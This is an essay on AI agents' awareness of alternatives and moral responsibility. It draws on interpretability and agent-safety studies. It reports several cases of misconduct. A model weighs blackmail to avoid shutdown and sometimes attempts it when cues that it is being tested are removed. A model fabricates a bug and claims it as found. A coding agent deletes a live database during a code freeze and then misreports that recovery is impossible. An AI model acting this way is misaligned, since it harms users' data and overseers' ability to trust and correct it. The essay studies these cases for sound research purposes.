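$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

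The first formula averages the effect over many tokens and a thousand sample texts. The second applies that average to a particular hidden state, rescales the result, and ranks the whole vocabulary using $W$, the model's table for scoring words. The top-ranked words are those that this hidden state would, in a typical text, make the model more likely to write at some point.

These words affect what the model does. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, "Soccer" ranked high just before the answer. They replaced the "Soccer" component of the hidden states with the "Rugby" component, and the model answered "Rugby". They also asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the middle layers, although neither the question nor the answer contained it, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions,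 the replacement produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The workspace is small, since only about 25 of these word components are usually active at once, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the hidden states. When the researchers removed the strongest ones, the model could still classify texts and pick answers out of a passage, but it failed nearly all the two-step questions.

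The experiment closest to Shasta's case concerns line length. If a passage has lines of about 46 characters, the model continues it with lines of roughly the same width, so it must be using the count. But no numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing values in the forties with values in the sixties did not change where the lines broke. When the researchers asked for the line length, numbers appeared, the model answered 46, and the same replacement changed the answer to 65. The results were similar across eleven passages.

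So a model can use information that is not in its workspace, as Shasta may have used her knowledge of the hard shoulder, and can bring it into the workspace when asked. But in the experiment, the question itself brought the count into the workspace, so a correct answer shows that the information was available, not that it was in the workspace before the question.

### Was the rejected option in view?

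In one experiment, the model read a record of its earlier choices between A and B, ending with A, and learned that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad. The prompt told it to consider repeating its choice or switching. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Although the prompt named both strategies, only the one that suited the outcome was strongly present. Swapping the two sets of words reversed the choice.

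If occurrent awareness of an option means having it in the workspace at the moment of choosing, the model apparently chose without being aware of the alternative it had just read about. But it may have compared the two strategies a few tokens earlier or outside the workspace, and the lens may have missed a weak trace of the alternative. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that a model is considering an option just because the option is in its prompt.

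In another test, the lens did show a course of action that the model didn't take. Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovers an executive's affair and learns that he plans to shut it down that day. Before the model had written anything, the readout included "leverage", "threatening" and the first part of "blackmail". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the components for words such as "fake" and "fictional", which seemed to mark the situation as a test, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7 per cent.

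The model may therefore have considered blackmail and decided against it. But a list of words can't show whether "threatening" stood for something the model might do or for the kind of story it was reading. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens treats the workspace as an unordered collection and can't show how its contents are related. So neither the lens nor the work on Pythia-70m shows whether a model represents one act as an alternative to another. Because blackmail is wrong, awareness of it could matter only for praise, as the rescuers' awareness that they could shut the door did.

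The lens has other limits. It can detect only concepts that fit in a single token, so "ask the user first" would appear in pieces or not at all. Some of its lists make no sense to the researchers, and they do not know what brings a concept into the workspace. They also suspect that well-practised behaviour can bypass the workspace. An agent that has deleted old files in thousands of training runs might delete them again without "delete" or "archive" appearing there.

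In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), two outside neuroscientists, Dehaene and Naccache, comment on the findings. They first had several exchanges with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, during which the researchers revised their report partly in response to the neuroscientists' questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the results neither show nor rule out subjective experience in Claude.

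### What the written reasoning leaves out

Unlike the lens, an agent's written reasoning can present archiving as an alternative to deleting and give a reason against it. But that reasoning may not describe the computation that produced the act.

Sometimes the writing seems to be part of that computation. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the workspace, Sonnet 4.5 did much worse on arithmetic word problems if it had to answer immediately than if it could write out its steps. They suggest that the written steps stored information the model would otherwise have had to hold internally.

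But the text can also leave out something that is active inside the model. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap. They then wrote the start of its reply, choosing the option it had rejected. Straight afterwards, "BUT" in capitals appeared strongly in the lens. The model still argued for the option they had chosen in 88 per cent of cases, and it never argued for the one it had preferred. When they began its reply with a factual error or an obviously wrong statement of somebody else's preference, it defended the statement only 3 per cent of the time. These were answers rather than private reasoning, so the result can't show how often reasoning leaves things out, but it does show that a model can write fluent, one-sided text while there is an internal sign of conflict.

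In a test of another model, Opus 4.6, both the lens and the model's text gave evidence that it was considering an alternative. The model had to find a bug in some code, failed, and decided to plant one and claim to have found it. In its text, it then wavered between doing this and making one more genuine attempt. The lens showed "panic" when the model turned to fabrication and "fake" the whole time it wavered. This is the paper's clearest example of an agent considering an honest alternative. An agent that wrote only "Here is the bug" would be harder to judge, because it might have rejected the honest option or never represented it.

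Written text also lasts longer than a thought. Shasta's thought of stopping could fade in a minute, but once the agent has written that it could use the archive, the sentence stays in its context. Every later step can draw on that sentence, though the agent may still overlook it.

What a model would say if asked can also influence what it does when nobody asks. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted ten thousand unfinished agent tasks with questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and trained Haiku 4.5 only on thoughtful answers to them. They then gave the model transcripts in which an agent had faked a bug, and asked for a progress report without prompting it to reflect. They scored the reports from 0 (admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting it as real), and training lowered the average from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 word components related to ethics and reflection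 raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. The training apparently made the model more likely to have honesty in its workspace unprompted, much as someone who often has to explain herself may start to think ahead about what she will say.

### Telling an agent that it may stop

If an agent can know of an option without using it, merely mentioning the option might change what it does. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested this with the option of quitting. They used ToolEmu, a set of 144 scenarios. In each, a user gives an agent a harmless but incomplete instruction, and a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. Another run of the same kind of model scores the agent's safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

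The researchers ran 12 models with three prompts. The baseline prompt told the agent to use its tools to help the user. The second also said that it could quit at any time if it wanted to, and explained how. The third ordered it to quit in certain situations, for example if it couldn't rule out harm from any of its possible next actions. On average, the second prompt raised the safety score by 0.17 and the third by 0.40. Helpfulness fell by only 0.007 and 0.03, respectively. Some of the results are below, with the share of tasks in which the agent quit in brackets.

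| Model | Safety, baseline | Quitting mentioned | Ordered to quit if risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 1.46 (34%) | 2.22 (72%) |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.27 (30%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 1.75 (1%) | 2.11 (12%) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.88 | 1.21 (3%) | 1.30 (35%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.47 (1%) | 0.41 (0%) |

The baseline agents could already quit, because every agent finished its work by writing "Final Answer", and quitting meant writing the same words with an explanation of why it was stopping. The second prompt therefore described an option that the agents had but didn't always use.

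The rise of 0.17 is the better measure of the effect of mentioning an option, because the third prompt also gives orders, and an agent that obeys an order to quit hasn't shown that it knew it could quit. Four of the twelve models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 8B) account for about three-quarters of that rise.

Several explanations fit the gain. Perhaps the agents knew that they could stop and the sentence reminded them, as a passenger might have reminded Shasta that she could pull over. Perhaps they did not represent stopping partway as a possible act at all. Or perhaps they represented it as possible but not allowed, since their instructions were to help the user. Someone who tells a new employee "you can leave whenever you like" is usually giving permission, not informing them that leaving is possible. On that reading, the agents were aware of the alternative but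 not aware that it was permissible.

The wording makes the permission reading quite likely. The second prompt said that an agent that would like to quit *should* quit, so it encouraged quitting as well as mentioning it. It may also have hinted that the task was dangerous. Qwen 3 8B's results support this, because it quit in only 4 of the 144 scenarios. Moving all four from the lowest score to the highest would have raised its average by only 4 × 3 / 144 = 0.083, but the average rose by 0.33. Most of the change must have come from something other than quitting, such as more careful use of the tools or chance variation in the simulation.

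Researchers could separate these explanations by varying the prompt. They could tell one agent that agents sometimes stop before finishing, without saying that this is acceptable, and tell another that the user doesn't mind unfinished work, without mentioning stopping. They could also ask a copy of the baseline agent an open-ended question to see whether it can name the option.

Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that the agents have a "compulsion to act". In one example, a user asks an agent to send all his Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. The agent that knew it could quit noticed the ambiguity, wrote "To be helpful, I must complete the task", and sent the money to the first address. It seems to have known of a better option and passed over it, but its reasoning never mentions quitting. The option may equally have been in its context without coming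 up when it was needed, like the consultant's card in Ruth's locker.

### Noticing that something has gone wrong

An agent with an option such as stopping or checking its work also has to notice when to use it. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested how well models notice their own mistakes as they make them. Four open models of 7 to 15 billion parameters solved mathematics problems step by step. After each step, they rated their confidence in that step and in everything so far being correct. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared the steps with a reference solution to find the first error. In a separate set of faulty solutions, it had located the error exactly in 85 of 100.

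The models' confidence rarely fell much when they made a mistake. At the first error, their average confidence that they were on track was between 95.1 and 99.9 per cent, almost the same as in error-free solutions. Confidence fell by ten points or more at 8.7 per cent of errors in Llama and at no more than 1.6 per cent in the other three models.

Theron then changed the stated confidence at the faulty step and let the models continue. With a stated confidence of 10 per cent instead of 95, the models corrected themselves 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often. So in some cases a model could find the right line of reasoning once something made it doubt its current one. But the same change at a correct step made models abandon sound reasoning, and the share of problems they solved fell by up to 22.8 points. Telling an agent to doubt itself at every step would therefore be a poor substitute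 for noticing errors.

A model may be more uncertain than its stated confidence suggests. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) used the Jacobian lens to find directions in hidden states that correspond to words for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. Across three reasoning models and four benchmarks, a score based on these directions predicted unreliable answers better than established methods and needed no examples labelled right or wrong. Pushing a model's hidden states along these directions made it hesitate even on easy questions.

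That doesn't show that Theron's models privately doubted their wrong steps, since the two studies used different models. The score also combines the lens reading at the end of the reasoning with the average uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions, so part of its success may not depend on anything the model could report. But an agent might well write "97 per cent" while its hidden states register a problem. It would then resemble Shasta, whose eyelids drooped without making her think of stopping.

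### Options that an agent gets wrong

Agents can also act as though they had options that don't exist. An agent's software normally gives the model a list of tools, but the model can write a command for a tool that isn't on the list. If the server agent calls a nonexistent tool named "archive_records", the software returns an error and the agent has to try something else. In a sense the agent is in the position of Locke's man, who doesn't know that his door is locked, except that the agent has tried the missing option and failed.

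It is unclear whether the agent believed the tool existed. A command is better evidence of this than a remark, because the agent relied on it to do something. But a model may produce the command because it has seen many similar ones in training, without checking the list of tools. The question matters most when the agent doesn't try the tool. If it writes "I could message the user, but that would take too long" and then deletes the records, the lack of a messaging tool doesn't by itself excuse it under Levy's version of the condition. It matters instead whether the sentence reflects something that affected its choice.

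The best-known case of the opposite mistake is from July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent. The agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work.

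Lemkin is the source for what the agent told him. In a post that LatestLY embeds and the AI Incident Database reproduces from The Register's report, he wrote that Replit had said a rollback was impossible and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database, but that "the rollback did work". Fortune reports instead that he recovered the data manually and thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

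The agent may not have known about the rollback feature, or it may simply have written what a dramatic confession of disaster usually contains. The information existed, because a Replit description quoted by The Stack says that rollbacks include "any database changes". According to SaaStr, Replit later gave the agent mandatory access to its internal documentation so that it could suggest rollbacks, which would be a sensible change under either explanation. SFist (2025) reports that the agent admitted it had "panicked", but the agent made this statement after the event too, so it is no better evidence of what happened inside the model than the claim about rollbacks.

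The agent's false claim about rollbacks came after the deletion, so it can't explain or excuse the deletion. The agent could have left the database alone, and Lemkin's instructions had presented that option. The mistake about rollbacks concerned a later option, one open to Lemkin, who might have given up on his data if he had believed the agent. Replit has since prevented its agent from modifying live databases.

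## Who is to blame when an artificial agent overlooks an option?

Lena, a wedding photographer, rents storage from a small hosting company that Omar runs. A language-model agent manages the company's servers. One night it has to free space before the backup starts, and it deletes an old folder with Lena's only copies of last year's pictures. The company's manual describes a command that messages a customer and waits for an answer. The agent could have opened the manual but didn't. Its written reasoning compares two folders and never mentions asking Lena. We will assume, though it would be hard to establish, that nothing in its hidden states represented asking her either.

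Under the awareness-of-alternatives condition, a new employee who did this would not be directly to blame for failing to ask. Zimmerman and Rosen would look for an earlier moment when he knew he ought to open the manual but didn't. A capacitarian would ask whether he could and should have thought of asking. Talbert would ask whether the deletion showed that he did not care about Lena's work.

The capacitarian's question is easier to answer about the agent than about a person, because researchers can run copies of the agent on a hundred similar servers and count how many ask. But a smoke alarm that goes off in ninety fires out of a hundred isn't to blame for missing the other ten. These theories apply only if the agent is the kind of thing that people can blame.

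### List's three conditions

The philosopher Christian List (2025) thinks that an artificial system could have free will, which many people consider necessary for moral responsibility. *Can AI systems have free will?* sets three conditions for free will. The system must have intentional agency, meaning that it pursues goals based on states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities, meaning different actions it could take. It must also have causal control, meaning that it would not have acted without the relevant intention, and would act the same way if it had that intention in similar circumstances.

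List tests whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as an agent choosing between options. He adapts this test from Daniel Dennett, who holds that something is an agent if people can usefully predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. For List, a good explanation that treats a system as an agent is only evidence of agency, much as a driving licence is evidence that somebody can drive.

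A simple chess computer fails the test. A rule that turns each position into the next explains its play as well as saying that it wants to win and picks the best move, so there is no need to credit it with choices. Omar's agent does better. An engineer could in principle explain the deletion by listing billions of calculations, but it is far more informative to say that the agent needed space and thought the folder was out of use. From that explanation, Omar can also work out what would probably have happened if the folder had contained a file from that morning.

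List argues that alternatives belong to a coarser level of description than the exact numbers inside a network. If the software always picks the most probable token, those numbers allow only one result, so it may seem that the agent had no alternatives. But many different sets of numbers can amount to the same goals and beliefs, and they need not all lead to the same act. So an agent with those goals and beliefs could have acted otherwise, even if the underlying calculation could not have come out differently.

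### Does List require awareness of alternatives?

List sets no separate awareness condition, but his test involves some awareness. He says that when we explain an act as a choice, we assume that the agent has several options, somehow considers them in light of its goals, and picks one on that basis. This consideration may be quick and instinctive.

Omar's agent compared two folders, which is enough for this kind of explanation even if it never considered asking Lena. Yet asking her was plausibly one of its alternative possibilities in List's sense, since nothing in its goals or beliefs ruled out opening the manual and finding the command. The agent could therefore meet all three conditions without being aware of the most important option.

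List's earlier paper, *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), deals with responsibility more directly. An entity is fit to be held responsible only if it can judge its choices as right or wrong and respond to those judgements, has control over its choices, and has the information it needs to assess them, "or at least reasonable access to such information". List excuses agents that lack information through no fault of their own, such as people who are brainwashed or cut off from the facts.

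The manual was one command away, so Omar's agent seems to have had reasonable access to it. If it were also a moral agent, it could be to blame for not asking Lena. Adding the awareness-of-alternatives condition would remove that blame, or at least make it depend on some earlier fault. The condition would make no difference if the agent had thought of asking her and decided that waiting for a reply would take too long.

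List does not claim that any current system has free will, and he thinks free will is not enough for responsibility. Great apes, for example, plausibly have free will but largely lack the capacity for moral thought.

### Do language-model agents already have free will?

Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychologist at Aalto University in Finland, goes further. He argued in 2025 that agents built on language models meet all three conditions for free will, according to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*. His examples are Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary killer drone. In his abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, he writes that the only viable way to explain their behaviour is to suppose that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions.

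Martela calls this functional free will. He distinguishes it from physical free will, in which intentions would alter physical chains of causes, and he doesn't claim that the agents are conscious. List rejects the distinction because it may suggest that functional free will is a lesser kind. He thinks free will is only ever a feature of agents described as agents. Martela thinks free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, though Aalto University said in its announcement that responsibility "may move from the AI developer to the AI agent itself".

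Martela's argument has to rest mostly on Voyager, because an imaginary drone is weak evidence about existing systems. Even if Martela is right about Voyager and language-model agents do generally face alternatives, we still wouldn't know which ones an agent considered on a particular night. The agent's goals and beliefs explain well why it deleted one folder rather than the other, but not why it never considered asking. The best explanation for that may be that its training seldom rewarded asking, which has nothing to do with the agent's reasons. An agent might therefore pass List's test for what it did but fail it for what it overlooked.

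### Can an agent without feelings be blamed?

Other philosophers think the question of what the agent had in view doesn't arise. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that responsibility requires an agent that owns its acts as commitments. On this view, language models only map inputs to probable outputs, and sampling at random from those outputs is not choosing. List replies to such arguments that a complete low-level description doesn't rule out agency, because one could also describe a person as neurons firing. That reply is persuasive about choice, but it doesn't show that a model owns any commitments.

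Carissa Véliz objects that algorithms cannot be moral agents because they feel nothing. In *Moral zombies* (2021), she compares them to imagined creatures that act exactly as human moral agents do but have no feelings, and argues that these creatures cannot be moral agents either. A moral zombie could save a life without being glad and take one without guilt. Véliz argues that understanding what it means to hurt somebody requires knowing what pain is like. She also argues that a being without feelings cannot value anything, and so cannot act for moral reasons.

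Suppose a robot offers to carry a woman's heavy shopping. Véliz says the woman's struggle is an instruction to the robot, not a reason, because the robot does not care about her aching arms. Véliz also says nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons. That claim looks weaker now than it did in 2021. If Lena had typed that these were her only copies of the pictures, the agent would quite probably have left them alone. Véliz could reply that Lena's message would only have been another input, and that losing the pictures would still have meant nothing to the agent.

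The disagreement is therefore about whether a reason has to matter to an agent in a way the agent can feel. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that it does not. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack her passport because of it, without the belief feeling like anything. Semler says much the same about intentions and many desires, and argues that an entity without feelings could grasp moral concepts and respond to moral reasons. The belief that one could ask Lena seems no more likely to involve a feeling than the belief about Switzerland.

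Semler thinks that a moral agent needs access consciousness, meaning that information is available to systems such as memory and reasoning. This is close to what Levy requires for awareness. But an agent could need the capacity for this access without needing to have it for every option when it acts, and only the second requirement would excuse Omar's agent.

On Véliz's view, the awareness-of-alternatives condition makes no difference to whether the agent is to blame. An agent that clearly represented asking Lena and rejected the idea would be no more blameworthy than one that never represented it. A strict reading of the condition requires the agent to believe its alternative is *permissible*, and one might add that an agent without moral understanding cannot have that belief.

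Knowing which options the agent represented could still help to locate a human mistake. If the agent represented the option but didn't choose it, its training may have taught it to put speed first. If it never represented the option, the fault may lie in what Omar told it. Véliz says that if AI systems are not moral agents, someone else has to take responsibility for what they do.

### The manual that the agent did not open

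Suppose the agent can be to blame. An hour before the deletion, it listed the server's files and wrote, "There is an operations manual, but I have enough information to proceed." Skipping the manual looks like a benighting act, since it left the agent ignorant of the command for messaging customers. The agent also seems to have known that it could open the manual, because it mentioned the manual and decided not to read it. Skipping the manual may therefore meet the awareness-of-alternatives condition, although the deletion does not.

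Tracing the agent's blame back to its decision to skip the manual works only if that decision was itself blameworthy. Zimmerman and Rosen would excuse the agent because it wrote that it knew enough, not that it ought to read on. FitzPatrick would want to know how it behaves elsewhere. If it always reads the documentation before changing its own settings but not before deleting customers' data, it applies a standard of care in one place and neglects it in another, like Mr. Potter. If the manual was in a directory that the agent never listed, the agent was unaware that it could read it, so skipping it also fails the awareness condition.

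Tracing also assumes that the agent that overlooked the option is the same one that skipped the manual. Within a single run this is reasonable, because the decision to skip the manual stays in the agent's context. But suppose the agent skipped the manual last Tuesday, and the software has since cleared its context. Tonight's run has the same weights but no record of Tuesday. Thousands of other customers may be using those weights at the same time, and it would be strange to blame all those agents for Tuesday's decision.

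Tracing responsibility further back, to training, leads to causes outside the agent. The agent did not choose the rewards that taught it to skip manuals, whereas Nora, at fifteen, at least chose never to ask questions.

### The people who trained and deployed it

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* compares the maker of an AI system with a parent, who shapes a child but is not normally responsible for what she does as an adult. According to List, people bear responsibility for a system's acts only if they operated it knowingly and willingly, authorised its use, or designed it. Omar did the first two, and the company that trained the model did the third. But the comparison with parents understates the developer's responsibility, because a developer, unlike a parent, sells the system's services and can test it extensively before releasing it.

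What Holly Smith calls a benighting act leaves the person who does it ignorant. When Omar fails to tell the agent about an option, he leaves the agent uninformed rather than himself, so the question is whether he is to blame for that omission. The awareness-of-alternatives condition then applies to Omar and concerns what he believed he could do.

Suppose Omar switched off the messaging command because customers complained about too many questions. Then the agent did not have that option, so it could not have overlooked it. Omar removed it, knowing that he could have left it alone. If removing it was wrong, he is directly to blame for that, and he is derivatively to blame for the lost pictures if he could have foreseen a loss of that kind. If Fischer and Tognazzini are right about Jeff, Omar need not have been able to foresee Lena's loss in particular.

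Suppose that Omar left the command working but never mentioned it in the agent's instructions. Adding a sentence about it would have taken him almost no effort. The agents that Bonagiri and colleagues tested became somewhat safer, and hardly less helpful, when told that they could quit. If Omar knew that agents often need such reminders and didn't bother to include one, he meets the condition. If he assumed that the agent would read the manual as any new employee would, he may have seen no need to mention the command, and the question is then whether he should have checked. Skipping a trial run would be a benighting act in Smith's strict sense, because it would have left Omar himself ignorant of how the agent behaves.

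The same reasoning applies to the developer. If its engineers rewarded the model for finishing tasks without interruptions, saw it delete files without asking and released it anyway, they were aware of the alternatives they rejected. If nobody thought of testing what the model does when it isn't clear whether a customer still needs a file, then under the awareness condition the engineers aren't directly to blame for omitting that test. A capacitarian would be less forgiving, since checking what software does with irreversible commands is an ordinary part of engineering. Few developers can plausibly call the danger unforeseeable after the Replit agent's deletion of a live database made the news in 2025.

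Sometimes the relevant knowledge is divided. The developer may know that the agent rarely asks, while only Omar knows that many customers keep no other copies. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar problem inside one company, whose ferry, the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found the company "infected with the disease of sloppiness", but no individual was found legally responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. List proposes holding the company itself responsible. That doesn't help much with Omar and the developer, because they have a contract but no shared procedures for making decisions.

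### What does an overseer have to choose between?

Omar might ask an employee, Sam, to approve each deletion. Whether Sam is responsible depends partly on which options the screen gives him. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) studied how limiting people's options affects their sense of their own responsibility. Its 274 participants watched ten videos from a simulated delivery drone. In each video something went wrong, six possible actions appeared, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An apparent AI system left six, four, two or one of the actions available, depending on the group. In the first nine videos, it never removed the correct action.

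Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash than those with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from one another. The one-action group also made better decisions in the first nine flights, and no other restriction improved safety.

On the tenth flight, every action led to a crash, although some looked plausible. Participants with a choice still felt more responsible than those without one. This suggests that people's sense of responsibility depends on the options they think they have, as it presumably would for Locke's man in the locked room. But the groups with a choice had probably also crashed more drones through their own mistakes on earlier flights, and they may have been thinking of those crashes when they answered.

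Even the one-action group could reject the action they were offered. Participants in all groups rejected what they were offered in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. Faas and colleagues suggest this was probably because rejecting everything could not solve the problem, and they call the option to reject a pseudo-choice. It resembles the gangster's choice between poison and a gun, because neither choice offers an acceptable way out.

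Participants also held the system and its developer about equally responsible, and Faas and colleagues conclude that participants treated the AI as a moral agent. The questionnaire doesn't quite support this. The researchers asked whether "the system was responsible for the crash", and someone can agree with that while meaning only that the system caused the crash, as ice can be responsible for a skid.

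If Sam's screen offers only the two folders that the agent compared, Sam inherits the agent's oversight. He would probably feel responsible for the choice and might take the blame, although the screen left out the one good option. Unlike the participants, he can phone Lena, and if he knows that he can, he meets the awareness-of-alternatives condition. But if the screen and a seven-second limit keep him from thinking of it, the person who designed the procedure is more to blame than he is.

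### When nobody saw the option

Suppose, finally, that everyone was careful and the agent still overlooked the option. The developer had tested the model on hundreds of unclear deletions, and it had always asked. Omar's instructions had mentioned the messaging command, and he had run his own trial.

Philosophers call this kind of situation a responsibility gap. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* adapts Johannes Himmelreich's definition, on which there is a gap if something that is only minimally an agent does an act, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a normal human being who did the same thing *would* have been responsible. Whether Lena's case fits depends on whether a human employee would be to blame for deleting the pictures without thinking of asking. According to capacitarians, he probably would be, so there is a gap. According to the awareness-of-alternatives condition,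 he would not be directly to blame, though he might be to blame for some earlier fault, such as skipping the manual. Without such a fault, there is no gap, because Lena's loss would have been nobody's fault even if a person had caused it.

Even if no person were to blame for an overlooked option, that would not by itself show that the agent is. As List points out, a hurricane does not become responsible for the damage because nobody else is. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too demanding, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check quality.

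*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* makes a less ambitious proposal, strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for the harm their systems do even if they were not at fault. Omar would then have to compensate Lena regardless of what he, the developer or the agent had been aware of, and he would have a reason to buy insurance and to choose an agent that asks. The paper also supports fitting autonomous systems with Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's proposed "ethical black box", which works like an aircraft's flight recorder. For Omar's agent, it could show whether the manual was ever opened and what instructions the agent had received. It couldn't show whether the agent had represented the option of asking Lena without writing it down, unless it also recorded the agent's hidden states and somebody knew how to read them.
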